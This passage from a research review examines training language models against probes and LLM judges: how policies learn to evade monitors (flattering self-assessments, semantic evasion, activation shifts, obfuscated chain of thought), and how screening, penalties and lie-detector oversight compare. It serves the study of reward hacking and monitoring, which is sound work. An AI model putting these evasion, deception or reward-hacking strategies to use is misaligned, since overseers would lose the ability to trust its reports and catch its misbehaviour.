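That failed in one run, where the policy trained against the weak judge that read both reasoning and output, and learned to surround its code with hundreds of assurances that the code was excellent. The weak judges stopped rating its hacks as suspicious. The strong judges rated the hacks as more suspicious than before, but the policy used the same language around honest solutions, so they began to rate those as suspicious too. The strong judge that read both reasoning and output fell from a d′ of 3.75 to 1.25, and from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.810. If its scores were roughly bell-shaped, catching 90% of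 hacks would have meant flagging under 1% of honest answers at first and about half of them by the end. The probes came to rate everything as suspicious, and both they and the weak judges ended with a d′ of 0, no better than guessing.

A developer who looked only at recall would have seen nothing wrong with the strong judges. They still flagged the hacks.

The evidence is limited. The researchers trained one model a few dozen times in one environment, and they warn against putting much weight on any single pair of detectors. The results for the strong judge depend on small score changes, because the few hacks that got past it mostly moved its score from 1.0 to 0.9. In some cases, a detector left out of training degraded more than the one used in it, and the researchers do not know why.

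The experiment may understate how much training harms probes. The researchers applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text, so the policy could affect them only through what it wrote. In practice, probes might be applied to the policy's own activations, where they can also fail because those activations shift, as happened to the probe that Wong and colleagues used.

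The researchers conclude that training on LLM judges and auditing with probes will often work, but will sometimes badly mislead the developer. They want anyone who relies on a held-out detector to have some reason, from theory or experiment, to believe that it still works after training. That seems right, since their results were hard to predict by intuition.

### Hiding the reasoning from the detector

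The most popular split is to train on a model's outputs and keep its chain of thought for auditing. However, training on outputs can make the chain of thought less informative, even though no detector used in training reads it. Researchers call this feedback spillover, meaning that pressure on one kind of evidence damages another that the developer meant to leave alone. Wong and colleagues cite *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper by Jacob Drori and colleagues, as evidence that output-only detectors can have this effect.

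This is unsurprising given how GRPO works. Each sample gets one advantage, which the optimiser normally applies to every word of the sample, including the reasoning. Suppose a judge reads only the final answers and cuts the reward from 1 to 0 when it detects cheating. It catches 80% of the cheats that the policy planned openly in its reasoning, because those tend to be more obvious in the answer, and 40% of the cheats with vaguer reasoning. Openly planned cheats then earn 0.2 on average and the others earn 0.6, so training favours vague reasoning even though the judge never reads the reasoning.

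The policy can also learn a habit of harmless-sounding language in its answers and carry it into its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

Some developers also want to reward the reasoning directly, for instance for being readable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a rule that helps predict when this does harm, from Kaufmann and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. The rule predicts that conflicting reward terms make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, that orthogonal terms, where neither interferes with the other, leave it as useful as before, and that aligned terms make it more useful. The paper's experiments confirmed the damage from conflicting terms, which the models also had difficulty optimising.

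To apply the rule, a developer can imagine a policy that earns the highest possible reward for its outputs, and ask whether it would have to write reasoning that the other term penalises. A penalty for planning a hack conflicts with the output reward only until the developer closes the loophole, so the answer can differ between environments in a single run. A developer who doesn't know which environments have loopholes can't be sure how to classify the penalty.

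*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* offers the guess that rewarding readable reasoning is roughly orthogonal to most output rewards, but that penalising thoughts about reward hacking conflicts with them. The post also quotes a stricter rule from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that developers can safely reward either the process or the outcome but should not mix the two. Kaufmann and colleagues' results suggest that some mixtures are harmless, which makes their rule more useful to a developer who wants both readable reasoning and good outcomes.

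Their rule covers rewards that depend on the reasoning. Training on outputs can affect the reasoning even without such a reward, so a developer who doesn't train on the reasoning directly still has to check it.

### What counts as held out

In their exchange under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Bronson Schoen and Neel Nanda agree that some detectors should stay out of training. They disagree about how far those detectors must be from the training signal. Schoen wants them to read an earlier stage than the one used in training, which leaves nothing to audit once a developer trains on the activations.

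Nanda thinks some other way of examining the activations may still work after training against a probe. He mentions different kinds of probe and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also suggests that someone who trained against a frozen probe could probably audit the finished model with a new probe fitted to it, although he doesn't know whether this would work.

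The experiments give some support to each view. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the shift in activations was largest at the layer where the probe sat and absent much earlier in the network, which fits Nanda's view that the damage can be local. But distance from the training signal did not reliably protect a detector. In the six-detector experiment, the LLM judges lost accuracy when the policy trained against a probe, even though they read different evidence. The three unused judges in Wong and colleagues' coding runs also lost accuracy, although they were separate models with separate weights.

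One commenter offered reward models, which are language models trained to score answers, as a reassuring precedent for training on probes. A reward model often ends in a linear layer, so it is close to being a probe on the last layer, and developers have trained policies on such scores for years without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is loose, because a reward model computes its own activations from the policy's text. The policy can affect those activations only by changing its text, whereas it can directly alter its own.

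The disagreement matters most when nobody has tested whether a training method causes concealment. Nanda thinks it would be easy to show that it does. To make a case against the method, he would also want evidence that it had failed at its purpose, or that the tool it broke was useful. Schoen complains that companies don't wait for the test results. He points out that Anthropic originally optimised the chain of thought, and that OpenAI had to write a whole paper to show that doing so causes concealment. Even then, he says, OpenAI kept using deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules, without showing that this avoids the problem.

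Schoen has the better case on the burden of proof, at least for a detector that a developer plans to rely on. Keeping a detector's outputs out of the reward is necessary, but it doesn't establish that the detector still works. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a similar point by treating the matter as one of degree, which depends on how strongly the audit detector's mistakes correlate with those of the detectors used in training. A developer can estimate that correlation, and until someone does, the developer is only guessing that the audit is reliable.

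### OpenAI's split

OpenAI advises developers to train on a model's behaviour and keep its reasoning for monitoring. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for the evidence a company should assemble before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI tells developers not to show a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders that determine its reward, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. It also tells them to tune the graders to penalise models that exploit their environments.

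Companies have found it hard to follow the recommendation to keep reasoning out of training. OpenAI has disclosed that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Anthropic has repeatedly trained on the chain of thought by accident, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes. A frontier training run uses many environments and graders, so a developer who claims that the reasoning is held out should be able to produce a record of what each grader received.

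Hiding the reasoning from graders does not prevent spillover, so OpenAI also measures monitorability during training and again before deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Measuring it is a better safeguard than the grader rule alone, because it can reveal a loss of monitorability whatever the cause.

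A company could follow the grader rule perfectly and still find its next model's reasoning less informative than the last one's, for several possible reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry among researchers that changes in training procedure and data, and even further scaling, could reduce monitorability. OpenAI has since found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and wants the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

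### Dividing the detectors

Developers can start by comparing the kind of evidence each detector reads. If every detector reads the final answer, a change in how the policy writes its answers can mislead them all at once. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* arranges the options by timescale, from activations within a single step of computation, through the reasoning and the final answer, to an agent's behaviour over months of real work. Developers now do little training against detectors at the short end of this range and keep them for audits. The post suggests that training at the short end and auditing at the long end could also work, and cites an Anthropic experiment that trained the policy only against a detector that read its reasoning. The author takes the result as a sign that detectors that read the final output can remain useful for evaluation.

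Auditing the earlier stages can reveal a plan before the policy acts on it, and can reveal why it acted. Reasoning is the strongest candidate for auditing for now, since people can read it and monitoring it has caught hacks in real training runs. For most developers, that means training on outputs and actions, and auditing the reasoning.

Detectors that read different evidence can still share a weakness if they learned from the same examples. Two probes trained on one set of lies may both miss a kind of lie that the set lacks, and two judges with the same prompt will look for the same signs. A developer should build the audit detectors from separate examples and prompts, preferably with a separate team that doesn't see the verdicts of the detectors used in training.

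Examples of the specific hack are more useful for training than for auditing. Wong and colleagues collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them and used it for the penalty. This prevented all hacking when they repeated those three runs and suppressed it in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the penalty also weakened the probe, whose readings drifted by −0.32, at least as far as those of the standard probe, which had failed to stop the hacking. A narrow detector like this can be useful in training, but the audit needs broader detectors that might catch a hack nobody has seen yet.

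Reasoning about evidence and examples would not have predicted that training on a probe would harm the judges, so the developer also has to measure how much training on each detector degrades the others. Using a small model and tasks with a known loophole, the developer trains one set of runs on each candidate detector and one control set without a penalty, then scores all the answers with every detector. For each unused detector, the change in d′ minus its change in the control runs estimates the damage. Six detectors and ten seeds require 70 runs, or about 560 to 840 hours on one chip at the speed of Wong and colleagues' experiments. The developer can reduce this considerably by limiting the training runs to detectors that might realistically go into training.

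An average change in d′ can hide a rare but serious failure, such as the run in which the policy kept praising its own code. A more useful measure is how often the audit would have passed a policy that had learned to hack. If that happens in 4 out of 10 runs, the rate is an estimate of the 40% in MacDermott's calculation, though only for policies that learn this particular hack.

The hardest choice is where to use strong detectors, because they are valuable for both training and auditing. Training against a weak detector teaches the policy to hide its misbehaviour and can also make the auditing detectors less reliable, whereas training against the strong judge in the six-detector experiment mostly preserved or improved the other detectors. Wong and colleagues also found that more capable judges lost less accuracy when the policy trained against them. When GLM 5.1 supplied the penalty, the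 trained policies solved 19.4% of the test problems without the loophole, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. But a strong auditor does not make up for a weak detector in training. When Qwen3 235B supplied the penalty, GLM 5.1 lost 30% of its accuracy even though it was used only for auditing.

Some researchers would therefore keep the best detectors for auditing, use a few others to compare training methods between runs, and train directly on almost none. Comparing methods also creates some pressure towards models that evade the detector, but much less than a penalty on every training sample does.

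A developer with two strong detectors that rely on different evidence can train on one and audit with the other, after checking the pair on a small model. If only one detector is strong, keeping it for the audit and leaving the weak ones out of the reward is better. The developer can still use the weak detectors to find loopholes to close. This reduces the incentive to hack and puts far less pressure on the policy to hide its hacking than training on those detectors would.

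## Dropping flagged samples instead of penalising them

A developer who trains on a detector has to decide what to do with the answers it flags. The experiments so far subtracted a penalty from the reward. The alternative is screening, also called filtering or rejection, which leaves flagged answers out of the training update. Screening seems to protect probes from one kind of damage, but it also removes the penalty's pressure against misbehaviour.

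### The two updates side by side

Both methods start with a group of answers to one task. Write f_i = 1 if the detector flags answer i and f_i = 0 if it doesn't. A penalty of size λ changes the rewards before GRPO compares them:

r′_i = r_i − λ f_i

A_i = (r′_i − mean of all r′) / standard deviation of all r′

Screening leaves the rewards alone and compares only the unflagged answers with each other:

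A_i = (r_i − mean of unflagged r) / standard deviation of unflagged r, if f_i = 0

A_i = 0, if f_i = 1

Wong and colleagues implemented screening this way, but still applied the KL penalty to flagged answers so that the total KL penalty stayed comparable with other runs. A flagged answer therefore still pulls the policy slightly towards the starting model.

In their coding task, for example, the penalty is 3.0. The policy might make eight attempts at a problem, three of which are hacks, and the detector might catch two of those.

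| Answers | Reward before any penalty | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest successes | 3.5 | +1.29 | +1 |
| 3 honest failures | 0.5 | −0.77 | −1 |
| 2 caught hacks | 3.5 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 1 missed hack | 3.5 | +1.29 | +1 |

The missed hack has a positive advantage either way. But the penalty makes the two caught hacks less likely, and since they probably share much of their code with the missed one, this also limits how much the missed one is reinforced. With the penalty, the advantages of the three hacks add up to −0.26, so on balance this update discourages hacking. With screening, they add up to +1, so it encourages hacking.

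When flagged samples are dropped, higher recall only shrinks the total incentive to hack, whereas with a penalty, high enough recall makes it negative. As long as missed hacks score better than the average remaining answer, dropping samples leaves the incentive positive until the detector catches every hack.

Screening gives the policy less incentive to evade the detector than the penalty does. With the penalty, unflagged answers have an average advantage of +0.26 and flagged ones −0.77, so the policy gains by lowering its detector scores, even on honest answers. With screening, both averages are zero. The policy still gains when a hack goes unflagged, but it has no general incentive to make honest answers look different. Screening also does less harm when the detector flags an honest answer by mistake, because it discards the answer instead of making it less likely.

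### What gets through

Suppose half of 1,000 samples are hacks, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It lets through 50 of the 500 hacks and 475 of the 500 honest answers. Hacks still make up 50 of the 525 samples kept, or 9.5%. In general, screening multiplies the odds that a sample is a hack by

(1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

which here is about 0.105.

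The 9.5% understates the influence of hacks on the update, because reinforcement learning favours answers that score well. If every hack passes the tests and only 20% of honest answers do, the kept samples contain 50 successful hacks and 95 successful honest answers, so hacks make up 34% of the answers that the update reinforces.

A second pass might not work as well as the first. Suppose the developer trains the policy to imitate the kept samples and then filters its new answers. If the detector still catches 90% of hacks, their share falls from 9.5% to 1.1%. But the policy has learned from the hacks that the detector missed. If all its hacks are now of that kind, the second pass catches none of them, and their share rises slightly, to 10%, because the filter still discards some honest answers.

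The delay from screening also depends on whether the detector's misses follow a pattern. Suppose hacking doubles every 10 steps without a detector. If the detector misses a random tenth of hacks, the update reinforces only a tenth as many, so in a simple model doubling takes about 100 steps. If it always misses the same kind of hack, and that kind makes up a tenth of the total, those hacks keep doubling every 10 steps. Because they start ten times rarer, they reach any given level only about 33 steps later than hacking would have without a detector. Real detectors make systematic mistakes, so a developer should expect a delay closer to the second case.

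Penalties also fail when the detector's misses are systematic enough. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training tasks in which a weak detector flags some hacks but never others. When the researchers penalised the detected hacks, the policies ended up using undetectable ones at a high rate. The paper uses gradient routing instead, which masks parts of the update so that the policy learns the unwanted behaviour in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. Unlike screening, this method uses the flagged samples.

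### How hard a filter selects

KL divergence gives a way to measure how much a filter changes the policy. Suppose the detector accepts a share a of the policy's answers, always giving the same verdict on the same answer, and the developer retrains the policy until it matches the accepted answers exactly. Flagged answers disappear and every accepted answer becomes 1/a times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's answers, and the ratio is the same for all of them, so

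KL = log(1/a) = −log a

In the example above, a is 0.525 and the divergence is 0.64 nats (natural-log units). One pass can make an answer at most 1/a times as common, or about 1.9 times here, so a concealed hack that starts at 1 in 10,000 answers ends at no more than about 1 in 5,250.

Best-of-n sampling is a closely related method that draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If an answer scores higher than a share u of the original policy's answers, this makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy gives

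KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The true divergence equals this bound if no answers tie, and ties make it smaller. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this bound and similar ones for other measures of divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a tighter estimate. The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about the same as for the filter above, and only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

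Repeated selection adds up quickly. If a developer repeatedly keeps the better of two answers and retrains the policy to match, two rounds select as hard as best-of-4 and ten rounds as hard as best-of-1,024. With a filter, each round that trains the policy to match the filtered answers exactly adds −log a to the total selection pressure, where a is the fraction of answers that pass the filter in that round. A second round would add nothing if the policy had completely stopped producing flagged answers, but in practice it keeps producing some, so each step selects again.

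Screening out 5% of samples adds 0.051 nats of selection pressure per pass. Over 400 passes that comes to 20.5 nats, enough to make a rare behaviour hundreds of millions of times more common. Screening alone moves a GRPO run much less than this, because GRPO takes small steps and doesn't simply imitate the samples it keeps. But a filter that seems mild when applied once to a finished model can exert a lot of pressure over a training run.

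### Selection against reinforcement learning

Leo Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised policies against a proxy reward model and checked the results with a "gold" reward model that stood in for the true objective. Too much optimisation against the proxy lowered the gold score.

As KL divergence increased, best-of-n improved the gold score faster than reinforcement learning did, but also overoptimised sooner. At the same proxy score, the two methods had similar gold scores. So the damage seems to depend more on how far developers optimise the proxy than on which method they use. Best-of-n does little damage at ordinary values of n because it doesn't optimise the proxy very far.

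In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. A summary with the same title describes KL divergence as an unreliable way to compare the optimisation pressure of different methods. A developer therefore can't conclude that a screened run was safer than a penalised one just because the screened policy moved less.

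Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the gold standard, and fitted the curve from the earlier work on reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

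The constants α and β depend on the set-up. The score R rises until d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. This curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for the policy's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

These studies suggest that selecting samples does not reliably prevent a policy from exploiting a flawed score. But they measured answer quality, and the policy had only one score to optimise. In screening, the policy optimises a task reward while a detector removes some samples, so comparing screening with penalties requires separate experiments.

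### Two comparisons on the same loophole

Wong and colleagues compared screening with penalties twice, both times on the coding task where the policy can replace the function that runs the tests. The results at first seem to contradict each other.

The first comparison, published in December 2025, used three seeds per setting and 200 training steps. Before training, the policy hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training without a detector, policies hacked on about 79% of test problems. The researchers then applied penalties and screening, flagging samples with perfect labels, labels with random errors, a probe and an LLM judge.

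With perfect labels, the penalty kept hacking near 0%, while hacking under screening ended at 0.9% and was slowly rising. The researchers were surprised that policies trained with either method were also better at coding than those trained without the loophole.

The gap between screening and penalising was wider with imperfect detectors. Across all the settings, hacking rose above 20% in four screened runs and only one penalised run. Two of the three runs screened by the judge failed, as did one screened by the probe. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because if the two methods had equal numbers of runs and the same failure rate, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance about 38% of the time.

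Screening preserved slightly more coding ability than penalising. At the same detector accuracy, screened policies solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.3. Penalising a wrongly flagged answer lowers the probability of everything in it, including good code.

Some of the screened runs failed because the detector flagged too many samples. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of them, and dropping these shrank the batch and gave the missed hacks more influence. In a run with the judge, the answers grew much longer just as the judge began to flag nearly all of them. The judge was less accurate on long answers, so hacks got through, and few other answers remained to outweigh them.

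If the detector flags 90% of a batch of 256 answers, dropping them leaves about 26. At the same rate, there is a 51% chance that at most one answer in a group of 16 survives, and a single surviving answer has an advantage of zero because there are no others to compare it with. A developer should track the share of samples that the detector flags and pause the run if that share rises sharply, since the reward curve may still look healthy.

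The second comparison, in the 2026 paper, used ten seeds and 400 steps. When the researchers screened with a probe, they found no representation drift, but the policy still learned to hack through semantic evasion, using hacks the probe already missed. When they screened with a judge, they found no benefit over penalties. They nevertheless recommend screening over penalties for developers who use probes.

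### How both results can hold

The first comparison favours penalties because they stopped more hacking. The second favours screening when the detector is a probe, because screening didn't alter the activations. These findings are compatible, since a method can protect the detector and still fail to stop the misbehaviour.

The difference may come from how the two methods update the policy. A penalty rewards low probe scores across all answers, so the policy has a steady incentive to shift its activations. Screening removes that incentive on average, but a hack that the probe misses from the start still gets its full reward. In principle, screening could also favour hacks whose activations had shifted just enough to escape a flag, although Wong and colleagues saw no sign of this. Judges don't read activations, so they don't need protection from these shifts, which fits the finding that screening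 didn't help them.

The results with perfect labels are harder to reconcile. In the 2026 experiments, hacking emerged in four of ten runs even though screening removed every hack from the update. The earlier runs were half as long, so their 0.9% result may have been an early stage of the same failure. That result also came from only three seeds. If 40% of runs fail, there is a 22% chance that three runs will all be clean.

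The failures came from how the researchers defined a hack. They counted an answer as a hack if it replaced the test function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. They did not count answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, or answers that replaced it but failed even their own tests.

Screening kept both kinds of answer. An answer that solved the problem and also replaced the tests earned the full reward, so the optimiser reinforced everything in it, including the replacement. The policy could then write the same replacement on a problem it couldn't solve, which produced a hack. In one run that Wong and colleagues describe, these two kinds of answer eventually made up most of the samples that screening kept. A penalty based on the same labels would lower the probability of replacing the tests, because every penalised hack contains a replacement.

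A developer can reduce this problem by screening more widely. Wong and colleagues recommend using a detector that catches most attempted hacks, even if it also flags many innocent samples. They tested this on their medical task, where the policy hacked by flattering patients. Their probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65, and they set it to flag about 75% of hacks and 48% of other answers. One pass through such a filter only halves the odds that a remaining sample is a hack. But combined with easier training questions, the filter lowered hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored runs, to the level of runs without the loophole. Each change contributed to this reduction, and performance fell by 1.2 points.

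The same approach did much less in the biography task, where the improved design lowered hacking by 9 points and replacing penalties with screening made the result slightly worse. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks as they spread, and screening can do very little about the rest.

Screening is the better choice for a developer who wants to keep using a probe after training, provided the probe flags attempted hacks as well as successful ones. The evidence gives no reason to prefer screening when the detector is a judge. Screening works best while hacking is still rare. It can slow the growth of hacking, but it won't reliably reduce hacking that the policy has already learned, because it never penalises flagged answers.

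### Filtering one model's answers to train another

A developer can also filter after a training run. In offline filtering, they train one model without a detector, collect its answers, remove the hacks and train a second model to imitate the rest. This method applies the filter only once and never rewards the second model for hacking.

Dropping flagged samples isn't enough to make the second model safe. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that offline filtering still produced a model that hacked and was misaligned. The post suggests a possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in the text visibly expresses it. If so, a better detector won't solve the problem, because the samples that carry the trait contain no hacks.

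The post suggests that offline filtering might still be worthwhile if the first model was trained with reasonable safeguards and rarely engaged in reward hacking. A developer could also collect answers only from tasks whose scoring they trust. Imitation needs far fewer samples than reinforcement learning, so the developer could check each one more carefully. The post adds that MacDiarmid and colleagues did not try dropping flagged samples during reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show whether that would have worked better.

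In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested how much can go wrong when the labels are correct. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so the model had to write an exception for that case to pass every test. A system prompt encouraged this, and 28% of the model's answers were hacks.

The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected answers that were not hacks, and then filtered those again. Azarbal also checked many of the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that the LLM judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers, including the model's reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these answers in two ways, keeping the prompt that encouraged hacking or removing it.

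Training lowered the rate of hacking on new problems of the same kind when the prompt was kept, but raised it significantly above the original rate when the prompt was removed, even though every training answer was honest. The reasoning in the training samples seems to explain much of this increase, because without the prompt the model learned to think about passing tests unasked. Half of the samples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong.

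Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the effect partly carried over to other models. Training on the same answers without the prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o. It lowered hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it. Subliminal learning may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

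One commenter suggested instead that filtering might remove the problems that are easy to hack, and that on the remaining problems, talking about a hack could be the closest the model comes to hacking. Azarbal replied that choosing from ten answers often yielded an honest one even on problems with a lot of hacking, which weakens this explanation. Several readers asked for a test that trained on the answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed it would be informative. Until someone runs that test, the role of the reasoning is likely but unproven.

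The experiment is small, covers one kind of coding task, and depends on changing the prompt between generating the answers and training on them. Ordinary screening during reinforcement learning keeps the prompt the same, and screening that way reduced hacking in this experiment. The researchers don't think their mechanism explains why frontier models hack today. The mechanism matters more for offline filtering, where a developer may well collect answers under one prompt and train under another. Using the same prompt for both is an easy precaution.

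Removing samples with suspicious reasoning might also help, but it would turn the chain of thought into a training signal. A reply under the post acknowledges that the results seem to support training against a detector that reads the reasoning, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids. Dropping such samples puts less pressure on the reasoning than penalising them would, but the developer can no longer treat the chain of thought as fully held out from training.

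## Sending flagged answers to a better reviewer

Instead of screening or penalising flagged answers without checking whether the flags are right, a developer can pay a reliable reviewer to check those answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD.

They apply it to preference learning, where reviewers compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the policy to write the kind they prefer. A hurried or inexpert reviewer may prefer a confident lie to a disappointing truth. An expert would notice the lie but costs too much to use on every answer. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy says that closely examining one coding agent's transcript could cost thousands of dollars.

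### How the protocol works

First, experts label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on them. Cundy and Gleave used a logistic regression on activations from the model's middle layer, taken at the end of the answer. The developer then picks a threshold that gives the recall they want.

Next, the developer runs the probe on a much larger set of answers that need reviewing. Flagged answers go to an expert and the rest go to a cheap reviewer. In the experiments, a fixed rule stood in for both. An unflagged lie scored 2, a truthful answer scored 1 and a flagged lie scored −1. Each question had one truthful answer and one deceptive answer, and the rule chose between them at random with

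P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

An unflagged lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave's paper gives the second figure as 5%, which doesn't follow from these scores.)

The developer fine-tunes the model on the preferred answers to get a reference model, and trains a reward model on the pairs to predict which answers reviewers would prefer. Finally, the developer trains the policy, starting from the reference model, by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

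A company could set this up without realising it. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving reviewers a probe-based deception alarm amounts to the same thing if the reviewers check flagged answers more carefully.

### What the policy can learn about the probe

The probe affects only the preference labels. The policy's reward comes from the reward model, which never receives the probe's scores. But if the lies that the probe misses have something in common, the reward model can learn that reviewers like lies of that kind, and the policy can then learn to write them.

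This is an indirect form of semantic evasion. Representation evasion does not increase the policy's reward, because the probe scores only the original model's activations, before the policy starts training.

The detector's recall determines how many missed lies the reward model can learn from. Cundy and Gleave had 58,500 pairs for preference learning. At 70% recall, about 17,550 of them contain a missed lie, while at 99% recall only 585 do.

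Neither of the two main studies of SOLiD compared it with putting the same probe directly into the reward, so nobody knows how much the indirect route helps. In the closest available comparison, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact scores, including whether the probe had caught each lie. The probe then needed about 75% recall before policies became mostly honest, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model. Evasion therefore seems harder when the reward model has less information about the probe, though a more capable reward model could recover some of that information from the labels alone.

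### Lying and recall

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 synthetic conversations. In each one, an AI assistant is given some background facts, at least one of them awkward, and then asked a question that touches on it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.

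The researchers used 5% of the data for the probe, 5% for the final evaluation and the rest for preference learning. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether the trained policy's answers were deceptive, and its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time. The original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, often where the background facts included someone forcing the assistant to lie.

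They compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. DPO is off-policy, meaning the policy learns only from answers already in the dataset.

Policies trained with GRPO lied in 8% of their answers when the probe had 95% recall, and in 93% when it had 57% recall. A policy trained with DPO and a probe with 82% recall lied in 15% of its answers.

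Cundy and Gleave report lying rates above 85% for GRPO once recall falls below about 70% to 75%, though they put the threshold nearer 60% in one appendix. The threshold is only a rough guide for developers because it also depends on the reward model and the KL penalty. Their other headline figure, a lying rate below 25%, applies to DPO at realistic levels of recall. They give no similar limit for GRPO above 80% recall, although its lying rates were low above 90% recall. Even for DPO, a 25% lying rate would be no improvement on the original model's 22%.

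The high lying rates show that GRPO policies learned which lies would pass. At 70% recall, the lie is the preferred answer in only about 30% of pairs, so a policy that couldn't tell which lies the probe would miss would do better by telling the truth. DPO policies lied at rates much closer to the share of lies among the preferred answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these policies picked up the general preference for lies but mostly failed to learn which lies the probe missed. A GRPO policy can learn this by trying its own answers.

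The probe was still somewhat useful against the policy that lied 93% of the time. Nearly all the policy's answers scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more lies, though it would also have produced more false positives. The probe's failure was largely evasion, with only partial degradation. A lower threshold would have helped less with the DPO policy. Its answers also scored higher than typical truthful answers, but 85% of them were true, so many of the extra flags would have been wrong.

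### The strength of the KL penalty

The KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, mattered most when recall was mediocre. At about 68% recall, GRPO policies with β below 0.05 told undetected lies in roughly 90% of their answers, and raising β brought the lying rate down towards zero. At about 91% recall, β made much less difference. For DPO, β made no clear difference, and at about 90% recall lying stayed below 10% even when β was very low.

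A strong KL penalty helps here because the reference model is fairly honest. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers did not teach it to lie much, even when many of those answers were lies. If the reference model had been deceptive, the same penalty would have kept the policy close to that behaviour. A developer should measure the reference model's honesty before relying on the KL penalty.

The protection might fail with a better reward model or a longer training run. If the reward model scored missed lies one point above the truth, as the labelling rule does, a penalty with β = 0.1 would in the ideal case be far too weak to keep those lies rare. Many policies trained at that setting stayed honest, probably because the reward model had not fully learned which lies the probe missed.

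Cundy and Gleave also doubt that frontier developers can keep the penalty this strong, since training for reasoning models uses ever lower values of β. They recommend recall above 90%, off-policy training where possible, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate held-out detector to check for adaptation. However, DPO usually produces less capable models than on-policy methods.

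### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave couldn't predict whether SOLiD would work better or worse on larger models. A probe can separate lies from truth more easily in a larger model, but larger models are also better reward models, which can learn the probe's mistakes from fewer examples.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during each run to keep the divergence near 0.15, so that models of every size could move about equally far from their reference models.

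With the probe at 99% recall during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. The downward trend was robust for Llama at 80% recall and above. The trend for Qwen was noisier, but clear at 90% and 99% recall.

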